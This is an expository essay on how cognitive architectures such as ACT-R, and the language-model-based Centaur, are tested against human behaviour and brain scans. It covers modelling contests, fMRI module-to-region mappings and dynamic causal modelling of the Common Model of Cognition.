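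In the 1990 passage that ICCM quotes, Newell allowed that the mind might have parts or modules, but insisted that "they all mesh together to produce behavior". Models that share an architecture have more in common than the isolated theories he complained about in 1973, but they don't necessarily mesh. Schultheis left open how far modellers could combine their work in ACT-R without varying its peripheral assumptions. One test would be to load the chunks and rules from all 35 papers into one copy of ACT-R, with one set of parameter values, and see whether the combined model still fitted the data from every task. The modellers would first have to agree on which version of ACT-R to use.

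## Prediction contests: air-traffic control models and Centaur

Nobody can adjust a model to fit data that don't exist yet, so a successful prediction seems to be much better evidence than a good fit. Researchers also want predictions for practical reasons. Anderson and colleagues point out that education researchers can't try every possible way of teaching, and that armed forces can't start a war to collect data for their simulated soldiers.

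### An ACT-R model that follows instructions

Anderson and colleagues tried to approximate true prediction with a computer game that imitates the work of an anti-air-warfare coordinator on a US Navy ship. The player selects an aircraft on a radar screen, gathers information about it, and enters its identity with function keys whose meanings change from menu to menu. Sixteen people memorised the instructions and played 20 six-minute rounds over two days. On average, they identified 12.1 of a possible 32 aircraft in the first round and 30.4 in the last.

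The modellers gave ACT-R the same 13 instructions as the players, in simplified English, rather than writing production rules for this task. A set of general-purpose rules retrieved the instructions and carried them out one step at a time. With practice, the model learned where things were on the screen, and production compilation merged the steps. The pause before the last keystroke fell from 1,738 milliseconds to 300, which is the time a finger needs to return and press again. The modellers estimated only two numbers from the data, the threshold for retrieving a memory and the time needed to understand a term on the screen.

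The model sped up at about the same rate as people but clearly missed their average at three points. Anderson and colleagues conceded that these misses would justify rejecting the model if the aim were to match the average exactly. They still leaned towards a positive verdict, because the model had come close to the right times with largely standard settings.

Eye movements were a better test of the model because the modellers had not adjusted anything to fit them. People and the model divided their gaze among the regions of the screen in very similar proportions while gathering information about an aircraft. The match was worse while they were selecting the next aircraft. In early rounds, the model's gaze stayed on the function-key menu while it determined its next action, whereas people looked elsewhere. Both looked mainly at the menu while entering an aircraft's identity, but with practice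 the model's gaze moved back to the radar more than people's did.

The comparison also left out the 51 per cent of people's eye movements that went to places with no information or off the screen. The model never looks at such places, so Anderson and colleagues compared only the time spent on the three useful regions.

### AMBR: four architectures and one task

Anderson and colleagues noted that researchers had typically applied different architectures to different tasks, which makes it hard to know whether a rival would have done as well. The Agent-Based Modeling and Behavior Representation (AMBR) project gave several teams the same task. According to Gluck, Pew and Young (2005), in *Modeling Human Behavior With Integrated Cognitive Architectures*, the US Air Force Research Laboratory was the main sponsor because the simulated people in military exercises behaved in very rudimentary ways.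 A research company, BBN Technologies, designed the experiments and supplied a simplified air-traffic control simulation that either a person or a model could operate.

Carnegie Mellon University entered ACT-R. George Mason University and Soar Technology entered EPIC-Soar, which combines Soar with EPIC's systems for perception and movement. CHI Systems entered COGNET/iGEN, and a group from the Air Force laboratory entered its own architecture, D-COG.

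The first experiment tested multitasking. *The AMBR Model Comparison Project* (Gluck and Young, 2001) reports that all four models approximated the trends and averages in the human data, although each architecture managed multitasking differently. A good fit therefore did not identify a single mechanism, as in the dispute between ACT-R and EPIC.

The second experiment added a category-learning task and a test on unseen data. Gluck and Pew, in *The AMBR Model Comparison Project*, describe the design. Pilots asked to change altitude, and the controller had to learn from feedback which requests to accept. The right answer depended on three properties of the aircraft, each with two values: its remaining fuel, its size and the turbulence around it. That makes eight kinds of aircraft, which BBN sorted into "accept" and "reject" in three ways taken from a classic 1961 study:

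- **Type I:** one property decides, for example accept whenever turbulence is low.
- **Type III:** one property decides, but with exceptions.
- **Type VI:** no simple rule works, because changing any single property reverses the right answer.

The controllers had to handle 16 altitude requests and hand over 0, 12 or 16 aircraft to neighbouring controllers. BBN randomly assigned ten people to each of the nine combinations of three category structures and three workloads. After an hour of training, each person worked through eight ten-minute scenarios. The teams' models had to reproduce how errors declined with practice, as well as response times and mistakes on both tasks. They also had to produce workload ratings, as the participants did.

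The modellers received the human learning data while they were still building their models, and the organisers expected the models to fit those data fairly well. The organisers therefore added a transfer test and did not give the modellers its human results in advance.

An invented example shows why such a test can separate models that fit the learning data equally well. Suppose that in the Type VI condition every aircraft has either 20 or 40 per cent of its fuel left. One model stores all the training aircraft and compares new ones with them. Another labels the fuel "low" or "high", with a cut-off at 25 per cent, and then looks up the answer for that combination of features. Both could learn all eight answers at the same rate. Then a new aircraft arrives with 30 per cent. It is halfway between two stored examples with opposite answers, so the first model accepts it about half the time. The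 second model labels the fuel "high" and gives the same answer every time. An even split in people's answers to such aircraft would count against the second model, or at least its cut-off.

With ten people in each condition, only large differences between models would show up clearly. If people's error rates in a condition had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the average for that condition would have a standard error of almost 5 points, and two models whose predictions differed by 3 points would be practically indistinguishable.

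The EPIC-Soar team also tried something close to the integration that Newell wanted. They kept their air-traffic model from the first experiment almost unchanged and added an existing Soar model of how people learn concepts. Reusing two finished models gave them less freedom to fit the combined model to the data, so success would be more convincing.

However, some of the architectures had no way to learn categories before the second experiment, and their builders had to add one. A good result could then be due mostly to the addition. EPIC-Soar later gained a version of ACT-R's base-level learning and became EASE, short for "Elements of ACT-R, Soar and EPIC". AMBR therefore worked better as a way to improve architectures, which was one of its stated goals, than as a way to find out which was right.

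### What a ranking hides

Lebiere, Gonzalez and Warwick (2010), in *Cognitive Architectures, Model Comparison and AGI*, ran a later contest that judged models only on unseen conditions. The task was to keep a simulated tank at a target water level by adding or removing water in each of 100 periods, while the simulation also added water. The modellers received human data from four conditions in which the inflow rose or fell steadily. The organisers then tested the nine submitted models against data from 120 people in five new conditions. In three of these, the inflow jumped up and down, for example between 1 and 5 gallons. In the other two, every decision took effect two or three periods late.

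The delays led to large swings in the tank's level. Suppose the tank is 2 gallons short and someone adds 2 gallons. With a three-period delay, nothing happens at first, so they add 2 more in each of the next three periods, and the tank ends up 6 gallons too full. If they correct this in the same way, they overshoot by more in the other direction. In a simulation that allowed negative levels, this habit would produce swings of more than 10 million gallons by the hundredth period. In the contest, one model was at times 40 million gallons off target, and so were a couple of the people. Most people stayed within 2,000 gallons, and at least two of the three top-ranked models produced larger swings than people did.

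Taatgen and Anderson observe that there is no quantitative measure of a model's validity, so the organisers had to devise a scoring rule. They calculated each model's typical error and its correlation with the human data in all five conditions, ranked the models on each of these ten measures, and added up the ranks. The four smallest errors in two of the conditions were:

| Rank | Inflow alternating between 1 and 5 (gallons) | Two-period delay (gallons) |
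|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.39 | 25,559.66 |
| 2 | 3.98 | 25,560.64 |
| 3 | 4.33 | 25,560.74 |
| 4 | 4.45 | 25,560.80 |

In the alternating condition, the best model's error was little more than half that of the fourth. In the delay condition, the first four models were almost equally bad, and most of their error probably came from a few people who had lost control of the tank. Yet first and fourth place were three points apart in both conditions. The model with the smallest error in the alternating condition finished sixth overall. The winner of such a contest has done better than its rivals on average, but it may still have predicted some conditions poorly. The ranking also doesn't show which mechanism explains the winner's success, since the nine models differed in many ways.

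### Centaur

The largest attempt so far to predict human behaviour uses a language model rather than a cognitive architecture. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) took Meta's 70-billion-parameter language model Llama 3.1 and trained it further on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. They called the result Centaur and presented it as a step towards the unified theory Newell had asked for.

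Psych-101 describes every experiment in plain text. For example, one record describes two slot machines, B and C, and then lists which key the participant pressed each time and how many points they won or lost. The researchers trained Centaur to predict only the participants' responses, not the rest of the text. They left Llama's own parameters unchanged and added about 100 million new ones, 0.15 per cent of the original number. That is roughly ten adjustable numbers for every human choice in the data, whereas ACT-R's fan model had two for the whole experiment. A good fit to the training data would therefore be very weak evidence for the model, so Centaur has to be judged on data it has not seen.

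The researchers trained Centaur on 90 per cent of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the others. The score for one choice is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to what the person actually did. Lower is better, and guessing between two equally likely options scores 0.69. They then tested Centaur on three experiments that were not in Psych-101. The average scores were:

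| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

A score of 0.44 means that Centaur typically gave people's choices a probability of about 64 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for the specialised models. Centaur beat the specialised model in every experiment but one. The specialised models included leading theories of how people judge risks, sort things into categories and learn from rewards, but each covers only a narrow range of tasks.

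Centaur's lead is real, but its large size in the test with three slot machines is partly due to the poor performance of the specialised model, which did hardly better than chance (guessing would score 1.10). Psych-101 contained tasks with two slot machines and with more than three, so three was new but within the range of Centaur's training. Logical reasoning was further from anything in Psych-101, and training improved the score there too, but there was no specialised model for comparison.

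In all these tests, Centaur predicted each choice with the person's real earlier choices as input. The researchers also ran a harder test on three tasks, in which Centaur's own earlier choices replaced the person's. On one task, it earned an average of 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored unfamiliar options in a similar way.

Another was the *two-step task*, in which a player picks one of two spaceships, lands on a planet and asks an alien for treasure. In the usual version, each ship mostly flies to one planet but sometimes ends up on the other. Suppose a ship flies to its less likely planet and the player finds treasure there. A *model-free* learner takes the same ship again because that choice led to treasure, whereas a *model-based* learner takes the other ship, which is more likely to reach that planet. Some people mainly use one strategy, some the other, and some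 mix them. Centaur's simulated players showed the same spread.

The evidence from brain activity is weaker. Binz and colleagues report that Centaur's internal activity predicted human brain activity better than Llama's did. One of their analyses used brain scans of five people who each read 1,000 six-word sentences. Training Llama on the psychology experiments raised the correlation between predicted and actual activity by an average of only 0.007 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.0002 to 0.013), and the improvement was not significant in any single layer. Llama predicted brain activity almost as well before this training, so the result mainly shows that the training did not make the predictions worse.

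### A model of behaviour without cognition?

*Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur is on the way to a unified model of behaviour, "*sans* cognition". A unified theory in Newell's sense specifies mechanisms, such as a memory whose contents fade or a rule system that does one thing at a time, but Centaur specifies none. It could probably also model any data with some statistical regularity, including data that did not come from humans.

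Binz and colleagues ran a related test of Centaur, using economic games in which participants had to predict the moves of either other people or an artificial agent. Centaur correctly predicted 64 per cent of the human moves but only 35 per cent of the artificial agent's. The people in the original study had also found the artificial agent harder to predict.

But this doesn't answer the objection, which is about what the same method could have produced from different data. If researchers trained Llama on the artificial agent's choices, it would probably learn to predict those instead. Schultheis made a similar complaint about ACT-R, where a modeller can write rules that solve small sums more slowly than large ones. Both systems behave like humans largely because of the data or rules people gave them, though ACT-R at least imposes some limits of its own, such as 50 milliseconds per rule.

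Memory tasks show how ACT-R and Centaur differ. In one of the Psych-101 tasks, people see a stream of letters and say whether each one matches the letter two places back. They make mistakes because they forget. In ACT-R, the activation of memories decays, so forgetting follows from the architecture. Centaur's input still contains the earlier letters, so it doesn't have to forget them. If it makes human-like mistakes, it has learned to imitate them. The two models might make the same predictions for ordinary lists but different ones for a list ten times as long as any in the training data. ACT-R's equations would still imply forgetting, but Centaur's design doesn't guarantee it.

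*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) points out that Centaur has no explicit mechanism for working out where each spaceship in the two-step task is likely to go, even though it reproduced the full range of human strategies, including the poorer, model-free one. Its behaviour in this task is therefore weak evidence that it reasons as people do.

A network can learn a mechanism that nobody explicitly built into it. For example, researchers found a Fourier transform in a small network that had learned modular addition. Centaur may likewise have developed something like model-based planning during training, and only examining its internal computations could settle whether it did. The 2025 paper suggests such a study and describes the next step as translating Centaur into a unified theory, so it claims less than the critics' title implies. *Not Even Wrong* denies that there is any path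 from the present Centaur to such a theory.

### From a good predictor to an explanation

Binz and colleagues tried one such path on a small scale. They chose an experiment in which people saw whether each of four experts had rated each of two products positively, then decided which product was better. The experts were right 90, 80, 70 and 60 per cent of the time. The original study had considered three strategies: adding up the ratings weighted by reliability, counting them equally, or following the most reliable expert who preferred one of the products.

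The researchers first used another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to generate a possible explanation of people's choices. The explanation was that people count the positive ratings and consult the most reliable expert only if there is a tie. The researchers turned this rule into a formal model, which did better than all three original strategies, with an AIC of 181.7 (lower is better). But Centaur's AIC was 72.5, so people's choices contained regularities that the new model didn't capture.

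The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not. In all of them, people chose the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert preferred it. People evidently considered reliability even when the ratings were not tied. When the researchers replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of counting and following the best expert, the AIC fell to 71.7, slightly better than Centaur's.

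Centaur was useful here even though nobody knew how it worked. If a model predicts choices better than a theory does, the theory has missed something, and the choices that only the model predicts correctly show where to look. In a contest with only weak entrants, the best theory may win while missing most of what is predictable. But the researchers revised their rule after looking at the same choices they then used to test it, so the 71.7 is again a fit. To test the rule's predictions, they would need a new set of products and participants.

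Even a successful test of that kind would not establish which mechanism produces the choices. The final rule and Centaur predict them equally well, even though the rule is a short formula and Centaur is a network with 70 billion parameters. The formula also might not describe any individual. If some people always count ratings and others always follow the best expert, an average of the two strategies could still fit the group well, a danger Newell described in 1973.

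Eye movements and response times could help here. Someone who only counts positive ratings doesn't need to know which expert gave them, whereas someone who follows the best expert can stop reading as soon as that expert prefers one product. The two should therefore look at different parts of the screen and take different amounts of time. Centaur learned only which response people gave, but Binz and colleagues found that it can also help predict response times, because people tend to take longer over choices that Centaur is less certain about. That link doesn't show which mental steps people go through in that time. An ACT-R model of each strategy would have to specify those steps, and therefore where people look and for how long.

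## Matching ACT-R's modules to brain regions

An ACT-R model specifies every step between seeing a problem and responding to it, but behavioural data can test only some of those steps. *Using Data-Driven Model-Brain Mappings to Constrain Formal Models of Cognition* (Borst, Nijboer and colleagues, 2015) describes a multitasking model that makes 20 responses in a single trial. Between responses, it retrieves facts, encodes what is on the screen and updates its working memory. A modeller could rearrange or replace these steps without changing any prediction about behaviour, as long as the responses came at the same times.

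Anderson's group admitted it was uncomfortable with how indirectly keystroke times supported the goals it had attributed to players in its model of the anti-air-warfare game. The group turned to functional MRI for a more direct measure of what each module was doing. Active brain regions draw in more oxygen-rich blood, which the scanner detects as the BOLD signal. The group wanted the scans to guide ACT-R's development and did not expect them to prove the theory correct.

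### From a busy module to a blood signal

Each module needs a region before scans can test anything. By 2008, the group was using these pairs:

| ACT-R module | Brain region |
|---|---|
| Visual | Fusiform gyrus |
| Aural (hearing) | Auditory cortex |
| Manual (hands) | Motor cortex |
| Memory retrieval | Lateral inferior prefrontal cortex |
| Imaginal (the mental image of a problem) | Posterior parietal cortex |
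| Goal | Anterior cingulate cortex |
| Production rules | Caudate nucleus, part of the basal ganglia |

Anderson, Fincham and colleagues (2008), in *A central circuit of the mind*, describe how to predict the signal in one of these regions:

1. Run the task model and record when the module is busy. Call this record D(t), which is 1 while the module is busy and 0 otherwise.
2. Assume that each moment of activity produces a delayed response, H(t) = m × (t/s)^a × e^(−t/s). Here t is the time since the activity, m sets the height of the response, s stretches it in time and a determines its shape. The response peaks after a × s seconds. With a = 7 and s = 0.63, that is 4.4 seconds.
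3. Add up the overlapping responses. The predicted signal is B(t) = ∫ D(x) × H(t − x) dx, with x running from 0 to t. Mathematicians call this operation a *convolution*.
4. Compare B(t) with the signal from the region chosen beforehand.

The exact shape of the curve depends on m, s and a, which modellers often estimate from the scans, but two other predictions hold whatever these values are. If a module does the same work but starts 2 seconds later, the curve peaks 2 seconds later. The area under the curve is proportional to the total time the module is busy, so a module busy for twice as long should produce twice the area.

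The method is much less sensitive to the order of the steps. Each short burst of activity produces a response that lasts several seconds, and the scanner takes a measurement only every second or two. Swapping two steps in a model, such as updating a mental image and retrieving a fact, would shift both predicted curves by only a fraction of a second. The scans therefore mainly test how long each module was busy, and roughly when.

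### An invented algebra

In 2003 Yulin Qin and others tested these predictions with an artificial form of algebra, an experiment that Anderson and colleagues describe in their 2004 paper. Eight people had to isolate the letter P on one side of an "equation" made of digits and unfamiliar operators. For example, they could move a term to the other side if they inverted its operator. Each problem needed zero, one or two such transformations. People solved it in their heads, then entered the answer with the fingers of their right hand. They practised for five days, and the researchers scanned them on days 1 and 5.

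In the model, each change to the mental image takes 200 milliseconds. A transformation also requires memory retrievals, to find out what to do and which symbols to do it to. Qin's group estimated that a retrieval took 650 milliseconds on day 1 and, because practice had strengthened the memories, only 334 on day 5. Multiplying these times by the number of operations in the model gives the total time that each module is busy, in seconds:

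| Transformations | Imaginal, both days | Retrieval, day 1 | Retrieval, day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.30 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 3.25 | 1.67 |

The parietal signal should therefore increase with the number of transformations but not change with practice. The prefrontal signal should stay flat when there are no transformations, and its area should fall by about half between days 1 and 5. Every answer needs five key presses, so the motor signal should keep its shape and change only in timing.

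The scans matched this pattern in all three regions. Predicted and observed curves correlated at .98 to .99 in the parietal region, .96 to .97 in the motor region and .91 to .96 in the prefrontal region.

The correlations are less impressive than they look, because almost any model that is active early in a trial predicts a signal that rises and then falls. Qin's group also fitted m, s and a separately for each region. The fitted values put the signal's peak 7.2 seconds after the activity in the parietal region and 6.1 seconds after it in the prefrontal region, although Anderson and colleagues give about 5 seconds as typical. If the model had changed its mental image a second too early, a longer fitted delay could have hidden the mistake. A chi-square test, which compares a model's errors with the noise in the data, did not reject any of the three predictions. It came closest to rejecting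 the one for the parietal region, which had the highest correlations. The value there was 86.85, and the threshold for significance was about 89.4.

The flat prefrontal line and the effect of practice are better evidence. Each region had only one set of fitted values for all conditions and both days, so those values could not have made the predicted prefrontal signal shrink with practice if the model's retrieval times had stayed the same. But another architecture would make the same predictions if it also had a memory that speeds up with practice and a mental image that does not.

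### The caudate nucleus

The fourth region, the caudate, did not respond as expected. Qin's group had reported only the three cortical regions, and Anderson and colleagues added the caudate results in 2004. In ACT-R, production rules fire at a roughly constant rate whether or not the person is working on a problem, because people also think between trials. The caudate signal should therefore not have risen during a trial. It didn't on day 5, but on day 1 it clearly rose, by about the same amount for easy and hard problems.

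Anderson and colleagues reported the mismatch and said they did not yet have a theory to explain it. They suggested two possible repairs. Modules might differ in how strongly they are engaged as well as for how long. This would give the modeller a new quantity to adjust and undermine the prediction that area depends only on time. Alternatively, the caudate might respond to learning new rules, which happens mostly at the start of practice. Other studies had linked the region to this kind of learning, but the task model attributed the whole speed-up over the five days to faster retrieval, so this repair would also require a different task model.

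Neither suggestion came with a new prediction, so Lakatos would not have counted either as progress. Anderson and colleagues wrote in their summary of the experiment that the caudate tracks the learning of new procedural skill, but this explanation of the unexpected result was still untested.

The group kept the original pairing. In a later study, children aged 11 to 14 learned to solve equations such as 7x + 1 = 29. Anderson and colleagues compared four modules with four regions, and the original pairing, which matches production rules with the caudate, fitted best. This conclusion did not depend on fitted parameters. There are 24 possible pairings, so the result is reasonable evidence for this one as a whole, although earlier experiments had helped the group choose it. But the comparison requires rule firing to increase during a trial, whereas in 2004 the group had expected it to stay constant.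 A later grant proposal listed on Grantome included a plan to examine whether ACT-R's theory of the caudate should also cover learning from rewards.

### Predictions made before the scans

In *Using fMRI to Test Models of Complex Cognition*, Anderson, Carter and colleagues (2008) tested a model of equation solving that they called "sacrificial" because they were willing to see it fail. The model mapped six modules to six brain regions. Because people take different amounts of time on each trial, the researchers aligned the model's runs with individual trials at important events. They also accounted for correlated errors in successive scans. If one measurement is too high, the next probably is too, so twelve scans contain less information than twelve independent measurements.

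The model correctly predicted the signal in the fusiform gyrus from its visual encoding, in the prefrontal region from its retrievals, and in the anterior cingulate from its subgoals. The other three predictions failed. The motor cortex became active in anticipation, before the model prepared any movement. The parietal region did not show the predicted pattern, and the caudate had an early spike that the model could not explain.

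In *Testing fMRI Predictions of a Dual-Task Interference Model*, Borst, Taatgen and colleagues took a model from an earlier behavioural experiment and set m, s and a in advance. Nine people alternated between entering one digit of a subtraction and one letter of a word. In the easy versions, they had nothing to remember between responses. The hard subtraction required them to remember whether they were borrowing, and the hard typing task required them to remember the word and how far they had got. The imaginal module holds only one chunk, so when both tasks are hard, the model has to swap the module's contents at every step. Each swap takes 200 milliseconds plus the time for a retrieval.

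The model therefore predicted no parietal response when both tasks were easy and a disproportionately large one when both were hard, but the four measured curves were quite similar. Borst and colleagues then assumed that the region also responds to the locations of things on the screen, and added 0.57 times the activity of ACT-R's visual-location module to the prediction. The new prediction fitted the data closely. The researchers had not tuned the 0.57 to these curves, since it came from a different experiment in which people only had to press a key when something appeared. But they added the visual-location activity only after the first prediction had failed, and they called the idea tentative.

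The researchers also moved the memory region. The signal in the original region fell in four of the nine participants, so they chose a nearby region where it rose in everyone. They then counted memory among the three areas where the scans had confirmed the model, even though they had picked the new region after seeing the scans.

In *The Neural Correlates of Problem States*, Borst, Taatgen and colleagues (2010) ran a longer version of the experiment with ten people, who also had to listen to a story in half of the trials. They again made their predictions in advance and again explained the parietal signal with the imaginal module alone.

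One surprising prediction was that the motor signal would peak highest in the easiest condition. People click 20 times in every condition, but the clicks are further apart when the tasks are hard, so the curve should be lower and longer with the same total area. The scans showed this pattern, which rules out the idea that harder tasks make every region more active. We learn less about ACT-R from this, because anyone who knew the response times and the function of the motor cortex could have predicted it.

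The predictions about thinking were less well supported. The parietal region was active even when both tasks were easy. The extra rise when both were hard appeared only in the trials with a story, where it was barely significant (p = .049). The prefrontal region was generally more active in the harder conditions, but retrieving the swapped contents did not raise its activity further.

Borst and colleagues "decided against post-hoc changes to the model" because it had already explained three behavioural experiments. This left a clear record of what had failed. However, they argued that the missing prefrontal effect did not make their theory less plausible. The behavioural data had shown only how long retrieving and swapping took together, so retrieval might take almost no time. If so, the theory was compatible with an extra prefrontal rise or with none, and the scans of that region had never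 strictly tested it.

### Children and chemical formulas

In *Checking the ACT-R/Brain Mapping Hypothesis with a complex task*, Möbus, Lenk and colleagues (2011) pointed out that most of Anderson's studies had used simple algebra. They wanted to know whether the mapping would also hold when people could choose their own strategy.

*Checking the Brain Mapping Hypothesis*, by Möbus, Lenk and colleagues, describes an experiment in which 33 children aged 11 to 13 heard and read the name of an invented chemical compound and decided which of two diagrams matched it. The children could check the naming rules in any order, on one diagram or on both. The researchers built four models with different strategies and used the children's response times to estimate how likely each strategy was. They didn't use the brain scans for this, because matching children to strategies by their brain activity would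 have favoured the mapping being tested.

They then compared each module's predictions with every region, so a module could match another region better than the one assigned to it. The assigned region was the best match for hearing and, with most strategies, for vision. In the left hemisphere, the correlations were .69 for hearing and up to .65 for vision. The assigned region was never the best match for the manual, memory, imaginal, goal and production-rule modules. The memory module's predictions had a correlation of about .4 with its region on the left, so they explained about a sixth of the variation. The goal module's correlation was negative, about −.26, so the signal tended to fall when the model predicted a rise.

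Möbus and colleagues attributed the goal result to the design of their models, which all set one goal at the start of a trial and kept it. The models also always answered correctly, whereas the children averaged 55 correct answers out of 80, compared with the 40 expected from guessing. So the models probably left out much of what the children were doing, which could have produced bad predictions even if the mapping was right.

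The researchers planned to revise the models and look for better regions. If both change at once, a better fit doesn't show which was wrong. In *From fMRI Data To Cognitive Models*, Lenk, Möbus and colleagues (2011) combined the earlier models into a new one after the experiment. The new model fitted the scans better, and they concluded that the mapping was "not to be dismissed", although predictions for some modules were still inexact.

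### Deriving the mapping from data

Borst, Nijboer and colleagues settled the mapping first so that they wouldn't be changing the model and the mapping at the same time. They used an analysis of five published experiments, each with its own ACT-R model, which had located the places in the brain where the signal most closely followed each module's predicted activity. From the combined results they defined new regions for five modules, leaving out goals and production rules. They then tested these regions on two other experiments with different models. As they point out, a model can't be used to test a mapping it helped create, because the search has already picked out the places where that model fits.

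In the first test, 18 people solved problems such as 4 $ 3, which means 4 + 3 + 2, and the researchers fitted the model to their response times. In the second, 19 people tracked a moving dot, counted high tones or compared each letter with the one two back, either separately or two tasks at a time. The researchers fixed this model in advance. The table shows R², the proportion of the variation in the signal that the predictions explain:

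| Module | Algebra, new region | Algebra, original region | Multitasking, new region | Multitasking, original region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual (right hand) | .89 | .87 | .88 | .86 |
| Visual | .93 | .69 | .08 | .03 |
| Aural | not tested | not tested | .63 | .43 |
| Memory retrieval | .82 | .84 | .26 | .21 |
| Imaginal | .67 | .70 | .08 | .01 |

The new regions did about as well as the original ones or better, which supports the group's earlier choices. The two sets differed most for vision, where the new region responded to the moving dot but not to the letters, while the original responded mainly to the letters. Borst and colleagues concluded that ACT-R needed a separate module for spatial vision.

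The multitasking model had predicted the main patterns in people's errors and response times, but brain scans contradicted its predictions for the two modules central to its explanation. According to the model, counting tones and remembering letters compete for the imaginal module, so doing both should make the parietal and prefrontal regions much more active. Instead, the scans suggested that people used the imaginal module less when they did both. Counting tones alone hardly seemed to involve it, perhaps because people kept count by silently repeating the number.

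The second test wasn't entirely new, however. In *A Data-Driven Mapping of Five ACT-R Modules on the Brain*, Borst, Nijboer and colleagues had already used data from the multitasking experiment to adjust the manual region. Their first version fitted badly, so they restricted it to the strip of cortex that contains the primary motor area, and it then fitted well. The restriction makes anatomical sense, but the .88 in the table comes from this adjusted region.

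### Which process was it?

Inferring a mental process from activity in a brain region is called *reverse inference*, and it is uncertain because one region may serve several functions. Suppose the parietal region is active in 80 per cent of tasks that require changing a mental image and in 40 per cent of tasks that don't, and that half of all tasks require it. Seeing activity there then raises the probability that a person changed a mental image from 50 per cent to only 67. In the key-pressing experiment that supplied the 0.57, for example, the parietal region was active although people had no mental image to change.

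Researchers also disagree about what some of the regions do. One rival theory is that the prefrontal region selects among retrieved memories. Anderson and colleagues replied that ACT-R doesn't distinguish selection from retrieval, since a harder selection makes the retrieval take longer. This makes ACT-R consistent with the results, but it also means they can't favour ACT-R over the rival theory. The dispute about the anterior cingulate is easier to test. Some researchers think this region detects errors or conflicts between possible responses. But in a reasoning task, it was more active when people were preparing for a harder judgement and could not yet know the response. Neither the error theory nor the conflict theory would predict this.

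The modellers' main reply is that they reason in the other direction, from process to activity. Borst and colleagues claim that a region always responds when its module is busy, not that it responds only to that module. So if a region is inactive when its module should be busy, the model or the mapping is wrong, but unexpected activity may come from another process. The lower-than-expected parietal signal when people counted tones and remembered letters is therefore stronger evidence against a model than the parietal activity in the easy subtraction and typing tasks.

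A general increase in effort also cannot easily explain effects that appear in only some regions. Anderson and colleagues cite experiments in which a larger fan or a longer delay before recall affected the prefrontal region but not the parietal, cingulate or caudate regions. In another experiment, people either read a pair of words or had to complete it from a fragment. The prefrontal region responded equally in both conditions, and only the parietal region responded more when people had to complete the pair. Brain damage provides some evidence too, since injuries to the prefrontal cortex can impair memory.

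A modeller who finds a mismatch can still change the task model, the region, the modules assigned to it or the response function. For example, the group associated goals with the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex in 2004 and with the anterior cingulate by 2008. Fixing the mapping in advance prevents much of this adjustment, but the five models behind the 2015 mapping are all built on ACT-R's assumptions. If retrieving a fact and changing a mental image are not really separate processes, all five models are wrong in the same way, but the brain region matched to each supposed process could still be the same across all five.

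The curves also don't test how the modules communicate. ACT-R passes information between modules through its production rules, and therefore through the basal ganglia. Anderson and colleagues conceded in 2004 that this is "simply false" as a claim about all neural processing, because regions of the cortex also connect directly to one another. To test this part of the architecture, researchers would have to measure how regions influence each other as well as when each is active.

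## The Common Model of Cognition tested on 200 people's brain scans

Andrea Stocco and colleagues tested how brain regions influence one another, using a much simpler theory than ACT-R called the *Common Model of Cognition*. John Laird, Christian Lebiere and Paul Rosenbloom developed it in 2017 by comparing Soar, ACT-R and Rosenbloom's Sigma and writing down the assumptions all three architectures share. They originally called it the Standard Model of the Mind, after the Standard Model of particle physics.

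The agreement among architectures is weaker evidence than it looks, because their builders borrowed from one another. Soar's memory for facts came from ACT-R, for example, and ACT-R's modules for perception and movement came from EPIC. If one architecture contained a mistake, other builders could have copied it.

### Five components and nine links

The Common Model divides the mind into five components. In Stocco, Laird and colleagues (2018), *Empirical Evidence from Neuroimaging Data for a Standard Model of the Mind*, a preliminary test, each component has its own brain region:

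| Component | What it does | Brain region |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Takes in what the person sees | Visual cortex |
| Action | Controls movement | Motor cortex |
| Working memory | Holds and updates temporary information | Dorsolateral prefrontal cortex |
| Long-term memory | Stores lasting information | Hippocampus and medial temporal lobe |
| Procedural memory | Stores skills and selects actions | Basal ganglia |

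This mapping differs from ACT-R's, which assigns memory retrieval to the prefrontal cortex.

Sibert, Hake and Stocco (2022), in *The Structured Mind at Rest*, describe the Common Model as broadly a hub with one extra link. Working memory is the hub and exchanges signals with each of the other four components. The extra link runs from perception to action. The model therefore has nine of the 20 possible one-way links between five components. Because long-term memory has no direct link to action, a fact stored there can affect a movement only through working memory.

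### How dynamic causal modelling works

To test these links, the researchers used *dynamic causal modelling*, which Karl Friston and two colleagues introduced in 2003. It models how activity in one brain area is affected by activity in others, as Friston (2009), in *Causal Modelling and Brain Connectivity in Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, explains. Its simplest equation is:

dy/dt = Ay + Cx

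Here y is the activity of the five regions, dy/dt is how fast that activity is changing, and x records what is happening in the experiment. The numbers in A give the strength of each link, and those in C give the effect of the experiment on each region. A comparison of architectures goes like this:

1. Locate the five regions in each person's brain and extract one signal from each.
2. Write each architecture as a version of A. A missing link gets a zero, and the strengths of the other links are left for the program to estimate.
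3. Decide where the experiment enters the network. In the main studies, every trial stimulates perception, and the more demanding trials also stimulate working memory. The other three regions can respond only through their links.
4. Simulate the activity, convert it into a BOLD signal, and adjust the link strengths until the predictions resemble the scans.
5. Score each architecture by how probable it makes the data, with a penalty for complexity. Then combine the scores across people.

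The links between components affect how quickly activity spreads. Suppose perception becomes active at a constant level of 1, every link has a strength of 0.3 per second, and activity doesn't decay. With a direct link from perception to action, action reaches 0.15 after half a second. If the signal has to go through working memory, action reaches only about 0.01 in that time. The slow BOLD signal blurs this difference, so researchers need many scans to detect it.

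### Six rivals

The 2018 test used scans of 103 people doing four tasks, ranging from naming the colour of a printed word to solving abstract puzzles. The Common Model outperformed two alternative models in every task. One alternative linked every region to every other, and the other changed how the basal ganglia affect working memory.

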